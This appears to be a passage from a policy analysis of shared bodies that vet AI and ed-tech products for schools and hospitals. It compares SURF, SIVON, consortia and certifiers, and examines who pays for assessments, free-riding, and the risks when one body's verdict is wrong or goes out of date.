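A shared body could cover some of this without new science. Suppose a school counsellor in each of 100 districts spent a morning writing 30 messages like those a distressed pupil might send. If the tutor answered all 3,000 well, its failure rate on such messages would probably be below 0.1%. One counsellor's 30 messages could only rule out rates above about 10%. At a minute per reply, reading all the answers would take 50 hours, or half an hour per district. The body could also keep the messages private, as Gray Swan does with its tests.

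### Other shared schemes

Most other shared schemes collect documents, and few have anyone use the product.

| Scheme | What it does for buyers | Does it test the product? |
|---|---|---|
| SURF and SIVON (Netherlands) | Assess, negotiate, advise and check again | Yes, its data flows |
| Student Data Privacy Consortium (US) | Provides a standard data agreement and a public record of who has signed | No |
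| Safer Technologies 4 Schools (Australia and New Zealand) | Reviews vendors' answers and evidence against common criteria | Mostly no |
| GovAI Coalition (US) | Provides templates and publishes vendors' FactSheets | No |
| HITRUST (US health care) | Certifies a vendor's security after an outside assessment | It tests security controls, not the AI's answers |
| EU Cloud Code of Conduct | Has a monitoring body verify a vendor's own declaration | No |

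The Student Data Privacy Consortium mainly reduces the work of bargaining. A vendor that signs the standard agreement with one district can offer the same terms to others in the state, and a small district accepts them by signing a form. PowerSchool had signed such agreements, but nobody checked whether it kept to them.

Safer Technologies 4 Schools goes further because its staff read the answers and ask for evidence, which spares thousands of schools from interpreting the same form. A vendor whose documents are better than its product could still do well, as with any review of documents. The GovAI Coalition does less of this work. It mostly checks that forms are complete, so its FactSheets contain uninformative answers.

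In health care, HITRUST is the most established scheme. The vendor hires an approved assessor to test its security controls, and HITRUST then reviews the assessor's work, which is more scrutiny than a SOC 2 report gets. But the vendor still pays for the assessment, and a clinic learns little from it about whether an AI note-taker records allergies that patients don't have. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has worked with the Coalition for Health AI on guidance for using AI responsibly. A certificate based on that guidance would cover the hospital, so it would affect the vendor only indirectly.

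The European scheme has a similar limit. SCOPE Europe's *Verification of Declaration of Adherence* (2026) approves, until May 2027, Microsoft's declaration that it follows a code of conduct for cloud services. The buyer can be fairly sure that somebody outside Microsoft has considered the declaration, which is better than a self-assessment.

Schools could in principle combine the consortium's contract, which vendors already sign, with SURF's method for checking whether vendors comply.

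### Who pays, and who benefits without paying

Because buyers commission SURF's assessments, vendors can't shop around for a lenient assessor, as they can with SOC 2. But the buyers have to fund the assessments, and it is hard to stop organisations that haven't paid from using the advice.

Suppose an assessment and the negotiations that follow cost $300,000, which 400 members split at $750 each (these figures are invented). If the report is public, 100 members might leave and read it for free. The other 300 would then have to pay $1,000 each, and some of them might leave too. Keeping the report secret would give members a reason to stay, but outsiders couldn't check the body's work.

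The Dutch largely avoid this spiral because SIVON negotiated for all the country's primary and secondary schools, and the regulator wanted the ministers to encourage every school to accept the deal. A scheme with optional membership would need a grant or a benefit reserved for paying members, such as help with the settings. Dutch schools would value that help. SLBdiensten's *Onderzoek security- en governanceoplossingen en AI* (2026), a survey by a supplier of school software licences, found that capacity and complexity were bigger obstacles than technology, and that schools wanted clear assessments.

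Schools abroad also benefit. Google says that the Dutch assessment led it to plan new commitments on usage data for customers more widely, and SURF says that all users gain from the privacy improvements in Copilot. In this case, the informed minority is a whole country's schools, acting together as one expert customer.

Vendors can limit that, however. In August 2023 Google launched versions of Chrome and the Chromebook operating system specifically for Dutch education (Privacy Company, *Special version of Chromebooks for Dutch education sector*, 2024). Schools in other countries didn't automatically get the same protection. In December 2023 Iceland's regulator fined five municipalities over their use of Google's software in schools, and the next month Denmark's regulator found 53 municipalities in breach of the law. The regulators penalised the buyers or ordered them to make changes, although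 the buyers had the least control over the software.

Vendors also benefit, because a favourable verdict is good advertising. Google calls the Dutch result a "stamp of approval". A school in another country might assume this covers its own contract and settings, or even Google's AI features, but the verdict depends on Dutch terms and a long list of Dutch precautions. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) offers buyers another shortcut, a template for public bodies that have to write their own assessment. It would save a school time, but the company being assessed would have written the first draft.

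### When the shared body is wrong

A shared body's mistakes affect everyone who follows its advice. The harm this does depends on how well buyers would have done alone. Suppose 1,000 schools are considering a product with a hidden fault, and each has a 10% chance of spotting it. If the schools vet alone, about 900 of them buy the product. If they all rely on a body with an 80% chance of spotting the fault, there is an 80% chance that none of them buy it and a 20% chance that all 1,000 do. Even when the body misses the fault, only about 100 more schools buy the product than if they had vetted alone.

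The comparison changes if approval increases sales. If only 300 schools would have considered the product without the body's approval, about 270 would have ended up with the fault. The body still does better on average, with 200 schools affected, but its mistake now harms nearly four times as many. Approval could easily increase sales of AI products. Microsoft advertises that Copilot is the only AI product in the Netherlands to have had a full DPIA, and a cautious school may choose it for that reason alone.

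An approval can also become outdated. *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* (Knutsson, 2026) reports that from late January 2026 a bug let Copilot summarise emails marked confidential, despite settings meant to prevent it. SURF's specialists couldn't have found this bug in September. In the spring Microsoft also began sending some Copilot traffic to data centres outside Europe at busy times. TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature* reports that this was on by default for customers who joined after 25 March. Even a school that had followed SURF's September settings exactly would have needed somebody to notice the change.

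SURF has interests of its own, too. It negotiates the contracts that it later judges, and Privacy Company verified a deal based on its own earlier report, so both would find failure a little embarrassing. SURF will also soon be an alternative supplier, as its members will get access to an AI infrastructure for education and research from January 2027 (SURF, 2026). That should strengthen its bargaining position with Microsoft, and it also gives SURF a reason to judge Copilot harshly. Neither interest seems to have distorted the published verdicts, which criticise Microsoft in detail and still permit some use, but a cooperative that sells a rival product would do well to let someone else assess both products.

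The best protection is that others can check the work. SURF's report was public and long enough for Microsoft or a sceptical university to dispute particular findings. A second assessment also helps. Økonomistyrelsen's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026) is the Danish state's own 245-page assessment of Copilot. It may catch what SURF missed, and it costs very little per school when a whole country shares it.

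Members can also report problems the specialists couldn't see. SURF asks every institution that uses Copilot to send it copies of complaints about false personal data. A university that received two complaints in a year would probably treat them as bad luck. If 40 universities each sent in two, SURF would have 80 cases to compare and could raise any pattern with Microsoft.
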